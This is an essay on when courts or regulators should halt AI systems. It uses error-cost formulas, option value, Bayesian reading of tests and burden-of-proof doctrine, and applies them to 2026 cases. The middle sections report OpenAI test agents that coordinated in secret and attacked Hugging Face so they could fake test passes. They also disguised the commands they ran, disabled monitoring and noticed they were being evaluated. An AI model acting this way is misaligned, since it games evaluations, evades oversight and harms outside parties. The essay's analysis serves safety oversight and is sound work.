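| Run under watch for a tenth of customers for a week, then decide | $20 million | $4.5 million | $5.3 million |

Running the system under monitoring is now better than halting it, and a small trial is better still. This result depends heavily on how well the monitoring works. If a fault missed in the first week would continue to cause harm for the full four weeks, full operation is better than a halt only if the monitors have at least a 70% chance of catching the fault in that first week. An operator that proposes to "monitor closely" should therefore have to show how often its monitors catch faults of this kind. Monitoring is also little use against harm that stays hidden, such as a copied password that a criminal uses six months later.

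### When the decision can't be undone

The third and fourth rows of the table hold only if the harm can be stopped once somebody notices it. If it can't, it can be worth accepting some loss to keep the choice open.

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, takes the idea of option value from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. In their example, officials must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it, without knowing how valuable each use will prove. They can log a preserved forest later, but they can't restore a logged one. Fisher later stated the general conditions, which are that the costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one choice is irreversible. Under these conditions, the reversible choice has an extra value, its option value. Sunstein calls the additional amount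 worth paying for that choice an "irreversibility premium".

Publishing a model's weights meets the third condition almost perfectly. Suppose the operator in the four-week example wants to publish, and an unsafe model would do $200 million of harm a week for a year, whatever the review found. The expected cost of going ahead rises from $40 million to $520 million, while waiting four weeks still costs $19 million. The threshold probability for a halt falls from 2.4% to about 0.2%. Fisher's second condition matters just as much, because waiting for a review that won't discover anything has no option value.

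A decision can also become hard to reverse even when nothing physical prevents it. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, thought that officials who started a project without the legally required environmental study would be less willing to tear it down when it was nearly finished than to abandon it when it had barely started, so a late study might change nothing. As Sunstein notes, an early injunction protects the land and also keeps officials open to changing their decision. A company is likewise less willing to withdraw an AI agent that already has customers, so a halt before launch protects more option value than the same halt a month later.

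Option value doesn't always favor stopping. Sunstein points out that precautions can also cause irreversible harm. Some courts refused injunctions where stopping work would damage the environment, for instance by blocking a logging road and leaving diseased trees to infect national forests. Halting an agent that repairs security flaws could similarly do harm by leaving those flaws unrepaired.

Eric Brooks's *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (2023) tries to measure reversibility without weighing harms. For each choice, the judge estimates what share of its effects will become irreversible before the final decision, then multiplies that share by the chance that the choice is wrong. In the main example, a prisoner facing execution has a 40% chance of eventually persuading the judge that the death penalty is unconstitutional. Executing him now makes 100% of the effects of that choice irreversible.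 Delaying the execution for a year makes perhaps 5% irreversible, such as part of the cost of imprisonment. The result is 40% × 100%, or 40%, for execution and 60% × 5%, or 3%, for delay, so the judge should delay.

If both choices are equally hard to reverse, reversibility doesn't affect the decision and the judge follows the merits. In an example Brooks discusses, a homeowners' association sued a resident for keeping a 575-pound bear named Yogi. The neighbors' fear and the owner's enjoyment both built up steadily, so neither side had an option worth protecting.

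The same calculation gives different thresholds for two kinds of AI release. For a model with a one-year life, a four-week delay locks in about 8% of the effects of stopping it. Publishing the weights locks in 100% of the effects of release, so the judge should block publication if the chance that it should be stopped exceeds about 7%. If the model runs only on the operator's servers and its effects build up evenly, running it for four weeks also locks in about 8%, so the threshold is 50%.

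Brooks's test assumes that wrongly stopping something and wrongly allowing it are equally bad. That is defensible for a judge, whose job is to apply the law rather than decide whether an activity is worthwhile, but it doesn't suit a safety review. In the four-week example, Brooks's test would allow an ordinary hosted system to keep running because it has only a 5% chance of being unsafe, even though a week of harm is 40 times as large as a week of benefits. A safety reviewer should use Brooks's question about what becomes fixed, but should also weigh the harms.

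### The precautionary principle

People who want regulators to act before there is proof often appeal to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, contains a weak one. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers weak versions sensible. They are compatible with the error-cost formula, which does not require certainty.

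The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that this version "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids everything. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they remember dramatic dangers more easily than dull ones. They may also picture a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is, which Sunstein calls *probability neglect*.

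The objection is strong when a halt endangers people, as it might if hospitals depend on the system, but weaker when a halt costs only money. If customers can go back to last year's version for a month, the strong principle clearly favors a halt, and its real fault is that it would stop the new version on almost any suspicion.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) defends special precautions against irreversible harms and against catastrophes. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a low-probability catastrophe. Another is that politicians have an incentive to delay, because the costs of precautions are immediate and the benefits may come long after those politicians leave office.

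### Tiny chances of catastrophe

If the possible loss is large enough, however, even a tiny probability seems to justify a halt. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, examines this problem through attempts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Opponents sued because they feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but no court reached the merits. Johnson expected other technologies, including "artificially intelligent machines", to bring similar cases.

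If the loss of the Earth counts as infinite, the expected loss is zero when the chance of disaster is zero, but infinite when the chance is one in a trillion. Two physicists who studied the danger found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could describe either chance.

Putting a finite value on the loss doesn't help much, because changing the assumptions can reverse the result. Posner, the judge behind the injunction formula, valued human extinction at $600 trillion in a book on catastrophes. By his figures, an older accelerator on Long Island had a net loss of $100 million, so he suggested it might not be worth running. When Johnson lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000 and raised the yearly research benefits from $250 million to $350 million, the same accelerator showed a gain of $1.1 billion.

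If extinction is valued at Posner's $600 trillion, a one-in-30-million chance of it would justify a four-week halt that costs $20 million. Nobody can tell whether the risk from a particular AI model is above or below that threshold. Johnson warns that courts following "better safe than sorry" would let frivolous objectors stop any research too complicated for outsiders to understand. But if courts refused to hear such cases, scientists would be the only judges of whether their own work is safe.

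Johnson's solution is to ask how reliable the safety case is. Johnson quotes the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who observe that an expert's probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. If one in a thousand such arguments is badly flawed, and the chance of disaster is 1% when the argument is flawed, the overall chance is about one in 100,000.

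A judge can look for signs of error without mastering the physics, such as a very new theory, an unusually complex calculation, or experts whose careers depend on the project. The collider's defenders had also changed their argument. In 1999, physicists thought accelerators were too weak to make black holes. After theorists challenged this, the defenders argued that any black holes would evaporate. When a leading physicist questioned that too, they turned to evidence from white dwarf stars.

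These signs are good reasons to distrust a reassuring number. They are less useful for choosing which AI systems to halt, because new theory and experts with a financial interest are common throughout the industry.

A small chance of catastrophe can justify a halt. A 0.1% chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, which four weeks of lost revenue would rarely outweigh. Such a risk also rules out learning by monitoring the system while it runs, since the first failure could be the catastrophe.

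Requiring evidence of a specific fault helps keep this argument from justifying every halt, and so do two questions. The first is what the review could find that would change the estimate. The collider's critics had no good answer, because only a disaster could confirm their theory and years of safe operation wouldn't refute it. Evaluators who suspect that a model can help someone make a pathogen have a much better answer, because they can give the model test tasks and have biologists check the results. The second question is whether halting has its own small chance of catastrophe. Someone can always imagine that the halted model would have helped to stop the next pandemic, and that claim deserves the same scrutiny as the claim that the model would cause one.

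Some catastrophic dangers may be real even though nobody knows how to test for them. A four-week halt won't show whether they are. Anyone who wants a halt because of such dangers is arguing for a lasting ban, or for a halt until someone invents a test, and should openly ask a legislature for it.

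## Judging whether the evidence reaches the threshold

A 10% threshold is useful only if the decision-maker can tell whether the chance that a system is unsafe is above or below it. The decision depends on what one system would do over the next few weeks, in the form people would actually run, but little of the evidence is about exactly that. Incident reports describe what some system did earlier, tests take place in artificial settings, and forecasts are usually about AI in general.

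### What a failed test is worth

Suppose 2% of a certain kind of agent are unsafe, and a test flags 80% of the unsafe ones but also 10% of the safe ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 of these agents.

| | Unsafe agents | Safe agents | Chance that an agent in this group is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| After one pass | 4 | 882 | 0.5% |
| After one flag | 16 | 98 | 14% |
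| After two flags from independent tests | 12.8 | 9.8 | 57% |
| After two flags from tests that share a flaw | 14.4 | 68.6 | 17% |

One flag raises the chance that the agent is unsafe from 2% to 16 / 114, or about 14%. The chance is still this low, even though the test catches 80% of unsafe agents, because safe agents are so much more common that they account for most of the flags.

The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that an agent is unsafe start at 1 to 49. An unsafe agent is eight times as likely as a safe one to be flagged, so one flag multiplies the odds by eight, making them 8 to 49. A second independent flag multiplies them by eight again, making them 64 to 49, which is a probability of about 57%.

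One flag is enough to justify halting the agent if the threshold is 10%, but it takes two if the threshold is 50%.

The second flag raises the chance this much only if the two tests make errors for different reasons. Suppose both tests put the agent in the same simulated company network, where a badly worded notice makes restricted files look open to everyone. A safe agent that opens the files in the first test will probably open them in the second. If 70% of the safe agents with one flag and 90% of the unsafe agents with one flag get another, the second flag raises the chance that an agent is unsafe only from 14% to 17%.

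A second test that shares the first test's flaws can still flag 80% of unsafe agents and 10% of safe ones overall, so its published accuracy wouldn't reveal the shared flaws. Decision-makers should ask whether the second test used different tasks, a different grading method and preferably a different team. Running one test 50 times shows how consistently the agent behaves in it, but doesn't correct a flaw in the test.

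### Where the 2% comes from

The prior matters as much as the test. One flag raises the probability from 0.5% to about 4%, or from 10% to 47%. For a new kind of agent, nobody has reviewed 1,000 similar ones, so the prior is partly a forecast.

Forecasts from people inside a company deserve attention because insiders know things that outsiders don't. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress leads to catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". The quoted warning is a good reason to raise the prior for every advanced model, but a judge can't use it to tell which model to halt because it doesn't name a model or give a probability.

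Asking staff for numbers doesn't necessarily help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI doing AI research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier research showing that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

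The most useful forecast for deciding whether to pause a deployment covers one system over one period, such as the chance that a particular agent will access an outside computer without permission during a six-week review. People will then notice when a forecaster is wrong, and over time they can learn whom to trust.

### Tests of ability and tests of behavior

A capability test measures what a model can do, and a behavior test measures what it tends to do. If an agent breaks into a well-protected practice server, that shows it can break into servers. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that it can't, because better instructions or tools might have helped it succeed. Either way, the result mostly affects the estimate of harm, H, because an agent with few skills can't do much damage of this kind even if it behaves badly, while a very capable one may still behave well.

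Behavior tests bear more directly on whether the agent is unsafe, but they are reliable only if the model behaves the same way in a test as at work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document it published with the model in February 2026, describes a case where this was in doubt. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found no serious misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

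METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk that the same model would sabotage its users' work. According to PulseAugur, a news aggregator that publishes machine-generated summaries, METR worried that a model's awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment and that misbehavior might have gone undetected.

Suppose unsafe agents recognize the earlier test three times out of four, and always behave well when they do. The test then catches 20% of unsafe agents instead of 80%. A pass provides almost no reassurance, because it lowers the chance that an agent is unsafe from 2% to only 1.8%. A flag raises that chance to about 4%, instead of 14%. An operator that relies on good test results should also report how often the agent seemed to notice the test, and whether it behaved differently when it did.

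### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's July incident began as a test and turned into a real attack. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published in August.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and use one particular software flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve that way. Some agents, usually ones with impossible exercises, discovered that they could leave each other messages in the internal system that supplied their software. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

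Most seem to have attacked the company to learn how OpenAI would score the exercises, so they could fake a pass. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but thought an automated checker would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up such a check.

The incident is strong evidence that these agents could break into a real company, that OpenAI failed to contain them, and that hundreds would take part even though they recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks. It's much weaker evidence about the models OpenAI's customers use. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and has since deactivated. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had turned off its usual filters against hacking for the tests. METR thinks those filters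 would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

A judge could therefore reasonably halt OpenAI's large hacking tests on this evidence but let customers keep using GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who wanted to halt a newer model would need reason to think it shares the tendency, such as similar training or similar behavior in tests.

Ordinary work includes tasks that nobody can complete as instructed, so an agent that responds to one by attacking another company is dangerous even if impossible exercises caused the trouble. OpenAI could argue that they did, and that better exercises would prevent it. METR agrees that the impossible exercises led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

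The incident also shows that testing one agent at a time can miss what agents do together. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. METR found that together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone. A model might look fairly safe in many separate tests and still act this way when its copies can communicate.

The most useful evidence for deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next fix comes from the days before the attack. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the software system. On July 4, their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations, worked on the vulnerability, and switched to a fresh copy of the system on July 6. It approved a restart on July 7. By the following evening, agents were sending each other messages through the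 system again.

One failed fix is a good reason to require a test of the next one before restarting, even though it doesn't establish how often OpenAI's fixes fail. The reason is stronger here because this pause lasted only a few days and ended before OpenAI had closed off the agents' ways of communicating.

### What the investigators could and couldn't check

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation and agreed the list of questions with it. They covered what the agents did and why, but left out several questions that matter more for a halt:

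- whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would do something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes would work.

The dates METR's report covers also exclude the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report is therefore good evidence about a week in July, but a judge would need other sources for most of the evidence about the next six weeks.

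Within its scope, METR's investigation improved a great deal as it received more data. OpenAI first planned to give the investigators two days on its premises and about 285 records of agents' work. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they significantly expanded and revised their report each time. In total, they spent six days there and reviewed about 1,300 records. A decision-maker who acts on an investigator's first findings should expect them to change, and should set a date to look again.

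The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In more than 7% of the records, METR found cases where an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These cases were small experiments and easy to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, reviewers can't assume an agent's log is a complete record of what it did, and should compare it with records the agent couldn't access.

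METR had far too much material for people to read in six days, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to check, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem. The second agent ran on the same model and seems to have had the same blind spot, so its opinion probably added little independent evidence.

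### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's admissions

A company's admission is often the best evidence of what has already happened, because few companies would invent damaging facts about themselves. In a complaint, the California Attorney General says that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The news site NOTUS counted only 27 public disclosures, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a machine-run comparison of 14 outlets' coverage.

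If the 27 are all among the 80, OpenAI had kept about two-thirds of the incidents from the public. But the two counts may use different definitions, and other accounts disagree. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed none of at least 80 incidents. That can't be right if the Hugging Face attack is one of them, because OpenAI announced it in July.

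News reports of the attack also disagree on the number of agents. The Stochastic Parrot found that The Hill counted two and Newsweek about 700. The counts may differ because, by METR's account, hundreds of agents ran on two models. Someone deciding on a halt in the first few days may have only reports like these, and should find out what each number refers to before putting it into a formula.

Even if the total of 80 incidents is accurate, a decision-maker also needs to know how many test runs produced them and how serious they were. They could have come from a thousand runs or ten million, and they could be trivial lapses or serious attacks. The total does make another incident likely if nothing changes. The main uncertainties are then whether OpenAI's new safeguards work and how bad the next incident would be, and the state says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all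 the incidents it knows of.

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because the company tested dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI did not do the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

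These are allegations, and an unsworn complaint isn't evidence. If the state asked for an interim halt, it would have to support the allegations with documents and sworn statements. It could probably use OpenAI's admission. But whether the attack was foreseeable depends on what OpenAI knew in June and early July, and the company has most of the records.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misbehavior by its models since July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company pointed to its detailed technical report, the separate independent report, its notices to affected organizations and its stronger safeguards. The company also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According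 to Mills, OpenAI announced on the day of the lawsuit that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing.

OpenAI's published reports support its claim to have been fairly open about some serious incidents. The state's case includes OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The argument that other labs have the same problem is weaker. It may be unfair to sue only one lab, but if every lab has this problem, that's a reason to think OpenAI's next model is more likely to have it.

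The complaint asks for four kinds of final order:

- an injunction against the unlawful business practices, which could change how OpenAI develops and tests its models
- abatement, meaning that OpenAI would have to remove the danger that makes it a public nuisance
- repayment of money that it gained through those practices
- civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

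If a judge treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would come to just $400,000. The state may argue for many more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements to individual customers. But the injunction and abatement are likely to matter more, and the state must prove its case to get either as a final order.

### Evidence that only the operator has seen

California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An outside evaluator may see much more but be unable to share it.

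In 2026, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

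Readers can't check most of the basis for this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

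In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate by that measure, but it sounded more certain than Anthropic's evidence justified.

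In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A judge could give METR's opinion some weight because METR saw the private evidence and took no payment. But neither the judge nor an opposing expert could test that opinion.

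### Making the operator produce its evidence

When one party holds most of the evidence, courts can order it to disclose the evidence quickly, draw an unfavorable conclusion if it doesn't, or make it prove its side of the case.

*Expedited disclosure* is the least drastic option. In US federal courts, parties normally can't demand each other's documents until they have met to plan the case. A judge can allow it earlier, and many do if the need outweighs the burden on the other side. For an AI agent, the request should be short and specific, covering the logs of the incident, the results of tests for the same fault (including failed ones), and the evidence that the fix works. A judge can restrict confidential material to the court and a few approved experts. This answers most of Anthropic's concern, which was about other developers rather than judges.

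Logs can take a long time to review. Even with a cooperative company and generous computing power, METR needed three visits over almost three weeks to understand one week of agent activity. A judge may therefore have to order a short halt first and read the logs afterwards.

An *adverse inference* is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the party that withheld it. Under California's Evidence Code, weaker evidence "should be viewed with distrust" if the party offering it could have produced something stronger. In federal court, however, a judge can presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

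When an operator withholds evidence, how strongly that suggests its agent is unsafe should depend on how likely an operator with a safe agent would be to withhold the same thing. Suppose an agent has one flag and a 14% chance of being unsafe, and the operator refuses to release its internal tests. If 10% of operators with safe agents would refuse, and 70% of those with unsafe agents, the refusal multiplies the odds by seven and raises the chance to 53%. But if trade secrets would lead 60% of operators with safe agents and 80% of those with unsafe agents to refuse, the chance rises only to 18%.

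Anthropic's redactions are weaker grounds for an adverse inference than a refusal to show the same evidence to a judge in private, which would be harder to explain. A judge should therefore offer confidential disclosure before drawing that inference.

*Shifting the burden of proof* goes further. Whoever wants the halt must first present evidence, such as a documented incident or a reproducible test result. The operator then has to show that the system is safe enough to keep running. The EPA's hearings on suspending a pesticide work roughly this way. The agency presents its case first, but whoever wants to keep the product on the market bears the ultimate burden of persuasion.

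Shifting the burden of proof to the operator achieves very little unless the standard of proof suits the harms. An agent with one flag still has an 86% chance of being safe, so if the operator only has to show that the agent is *probably* safe, the operator wins without producing any evidence. If the operator has to bring the chance of danger below the 10% threshold, more evidence is needed. A pass on one independent test as accurate as the first would be enough, since it would lower the chance from 14% to 3.5%.

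This remedy suits AI halts best because it gives the party with the logs a reason to produce them quickly. An adverse inference can be too weak when the operator has a good excuse for not producing evidence, and expedited disclosure leaves the other side to search through material that the operator understands far better. The party seeking the halt should first have to show evidence of a specific fault, as in the serious questions test.

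But a US federal judge can't simply adopt this rule. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that the burdens at the preliminary injunction stage follow the burdens at trial. So a legislature that wants operators to justify running a system during review should also make them prove its safety at the final review. A company can adopt the rule for its own reviews immediately by requiring the team that wants to deploy an agent to answer the safety team's evidence.

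#### Does this punish candor?

The most serious objection to burden shifting is that it punishes companies for being open. If an operator monitors its agents carefully and reports 80 incidents, its critics could use any of them to shift the burden onto it. A rival that hardly monitors its agents has nothing to report and can keep running them. Companies would soon learn to monitor less or record less.

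In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR acknowledged that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It said this possibility had influenced its judgment in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. If an evaluator that depends on voluntary access feels this pressure, a company facing a halt will surely feel it more.

Silence doesn't reliably protect an operator. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control of its agents. Victims, outside evaluators and employees can all make the first showing, and an operator that has already investigated will be much better prepared to answer it. The rules can add to this advantage. If an operator reports an incident promptly, explains the cause and shows outsiders a successful test of the fix, that may be enough to keep the system running.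 If the operator hides the incident and someone else reveals it, the concealment is further evidence against the operator.

Regulators can also separate stopping a system from punishing its operator. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional safety violation to a confidential reporting system within ten days usually avoids a fine or suspension. The authorities can still ground a type of aircraft if they find a dangerous fault. An AI regulator could promise not to fine a company for an incident that the company reports promptly, while keeping the power to stop the agent.

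None of this helps much with a company that deliberately avoids looking. The best answer is to require companies to look. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. If a law required those logs, an operator without them could not meet its burden and would no longer benefit from not looking.

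## Weighing the harm of running against the harm of halting

The error-cost formula needs an estimate of the irreparable harm on each side, as well as the chance that an agent is unsafe. Whoever decides on a halt should therefore ask whether anyone could later repair the losses of the people the agent might hurt, and ask the same about the people who rely on it.

### What courts accept as irreparable

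Judges mostly ask whether damages, meaning money that a court awards after trial, would be an adequate remedy. In *Roland Machinery v. Dresser Industries* (1984), Posner gave four reasons why they might not be:

- The money may arrive too late to save the plaintiff's business.
- The plaintiff may need the lost income to pay for the lawsuit.
- The defendant may be insolvent by the time the court rules.
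- The loss may be very hard to calculate.

Besides these losses, which money could in principle replace, courts also accept losses that money cannot replace, such as injury to someone's health or privacy.

Laycock (1990) read more than 1,400 cases for *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* and concluded that the irreparable injury requirement rarely decides who gets a *final* injunction. Damages are adequate only if the plaintiff can use the money to replace what was lost, as with shares or wheat, so a judge who wants to grant a final injunction can nearly always call them inadequate. When judges refuse one, they usually have another reason, for instance that the order would be too burdensome or would restrain speech.

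The irreparable-harm requirement matters much more before trial. The plaintiff has to show a loss that will happen while the case is pending and that no final order could undo. Bray quotes Laycock's explanation that a court acting without a full presentation or time to reflect "is more likely to err". Running that risk makes sense only if waiting would cause a permanent loss.

Bray later argued in *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) that the Supreme Court had revived the requirement for final remedies in eleven cases. That dispute matters little for an interim halt, because courts never stopped applying the requirement to interim relief.

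### Harms from leaving a system running

Death is the simplest case. A court can compensate the relatives but not the person who died, so the argument will be about whether a death is likely.

Most other AI harms are partly repairable. *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) recounts three women's February 2026 testimony to Minnesota legislators about AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. A man they all knew had made pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One woman missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt. Damages could cover those losses, but nobody can reliably remove what she called "convincing graphic images and videos of me online for forever". According to other testimony, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them, so they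 may have nobody to sue even for lost wages.

Such harm can also build up quickly. A study that the legislators heard about estimated that one social media site's new AI tool made 3 million sexualized images in its first 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. At that pace, the tool would make more than 11 million during a six-week review if it were left running.

The harms of a data breach differ in whether they can be repaired. A bank can replace a stolen card number and refund the money, but no one can make a patient's diagnosis secret again. Only further leaks count in favor of a halt, because halting the agent won't bring back data that has already leaked.

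Even a purely financial loss may be irreparable in practice if an agent spreads it over many strangers. Suppose a faulty shopping agent costs 2 million people $5 each. The total is $10 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $5, and many victims will never learn the cause. A class action could recover some of the money if the operator's records identify the victims.

The operator's wealth matters for the same reason. If an agent did $200 million of damage and its operator had $3 million in assets and $10 million of insurance, $187 million would go unpaid. A plaintiff who only wants damages generally can't get a federal judge to freeze the operator's money until trial, because the Supreme Court ruled that out in *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999). A large company may be able to pay for the same damage. According to Minnesota's brief, SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, has set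 aside over half a billion dollars for possible losses in lawsuits, including some over sexual images. This makes a small company's agent easier to halt than a large company's, which is odd, but the small company's victims would be left worse off.

Published model weights combine several of these problems. Nobody can recall the weights, strangers can remove the safeguards, and a victim may be unable to trace the damage to any particular model.

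### Costs of a halt

An operator's lost revenue is a repairable harm only if someone can be made to repay it. States are immune from most damages claims in federal court. In *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC* (1996), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that economic loss counts as irreparable if nobody can recover it. An operator that a regulator wrongly halts may have no way to recover its losses, which would make them irreparable under this rule.

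Delay alone does not establish irreparable injury. In *EOG Resources, Inc. v. Lucky Land Management, LLC* (2025), an energy company wanted to start cutting trees and setting up drills on someone else's land before the court had decided whether its lease allowed this. The Sixth Circuit found that waiting would not irreparably injure the company. But the oil would still be there after the case, while the six weeks an AI model spends offline can't be recovered if customers use it for only a year.

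The operator's losses are only part of the cost of a halt:

- **Users who depend on the system.** The cost is especially large if they have dismissed the staff who used to do the work, or if a disabled person uses the system to communicate.
- **Medical and defensive uses.** A late diagnosis or an unrepaired security flaw can do permanent damage, unless another tool can do the job.
- **Lost speech.** The Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable. But Minnesota's brief cites a 2026 case, *Maixner v. Eidsness*, in which the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the judge had presumed irreparable harm from a speech claim instead of requiring proof.
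- **A competitor's lead.** Rivals may win customers during the halt who never return.

Courts sometimes protect an AI company's competitive position. In September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restrained an engineer whom xAI accused of breaching a confidentiality agreement (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*). But leaked secrets are a more permanent loss than a late product. A lab that has to take a model offline keeps its secrets and can usually continue its research.

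#### When customers switch to something worse

A halt can also push customers towards a dangerous rival, which affects both sides of the formula. Suppose an unsafe agent would do 100 units of harm during the review, and halting a safe one would cause 10. The threshold for halting is then a 10 / 110, or 9%, probability that the agent is unsafe. Suppose also that 40% of customers would switch to a rival that does half as much harm per customer as the unsafe agent. They would suffer 20 units of harm from the rival. The halt would then prevent only 80 units of harm if the agent is unsafe and cause 30 if it is safe, so the threshold rises to 27%. If the rival is twice as harmful as the unsafe agent, the threshold is 82%.

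An operator that opposes a halt because its customers would switch to a more dangerous rival should have to show how many would switch and how dangerous the rival is. If the rival is that dangerous, the regulator also has good reason to halt the rival.

The argument that users would do more harm elsewhere has some basis in the case of nudification. Minnesota's brief cites an estimate that 24 million people used "nudify" apps in a single month, and a specialized nudify site is unlikely to report its users. xAI, by contrast, says it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. But those numbers don't measure how much abuse xAI's tool made possible, so they can't show that its users would do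 more harm elsewhere.

#### One measured cost

Operators rarely publish figures on how much a restriction burdens their users, but xAI provided one after Minnesota banned nudification tools. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports that the company disabled the capability in the state and saw "more than a 10% increase" in moderation of image-editing prompts from users there.

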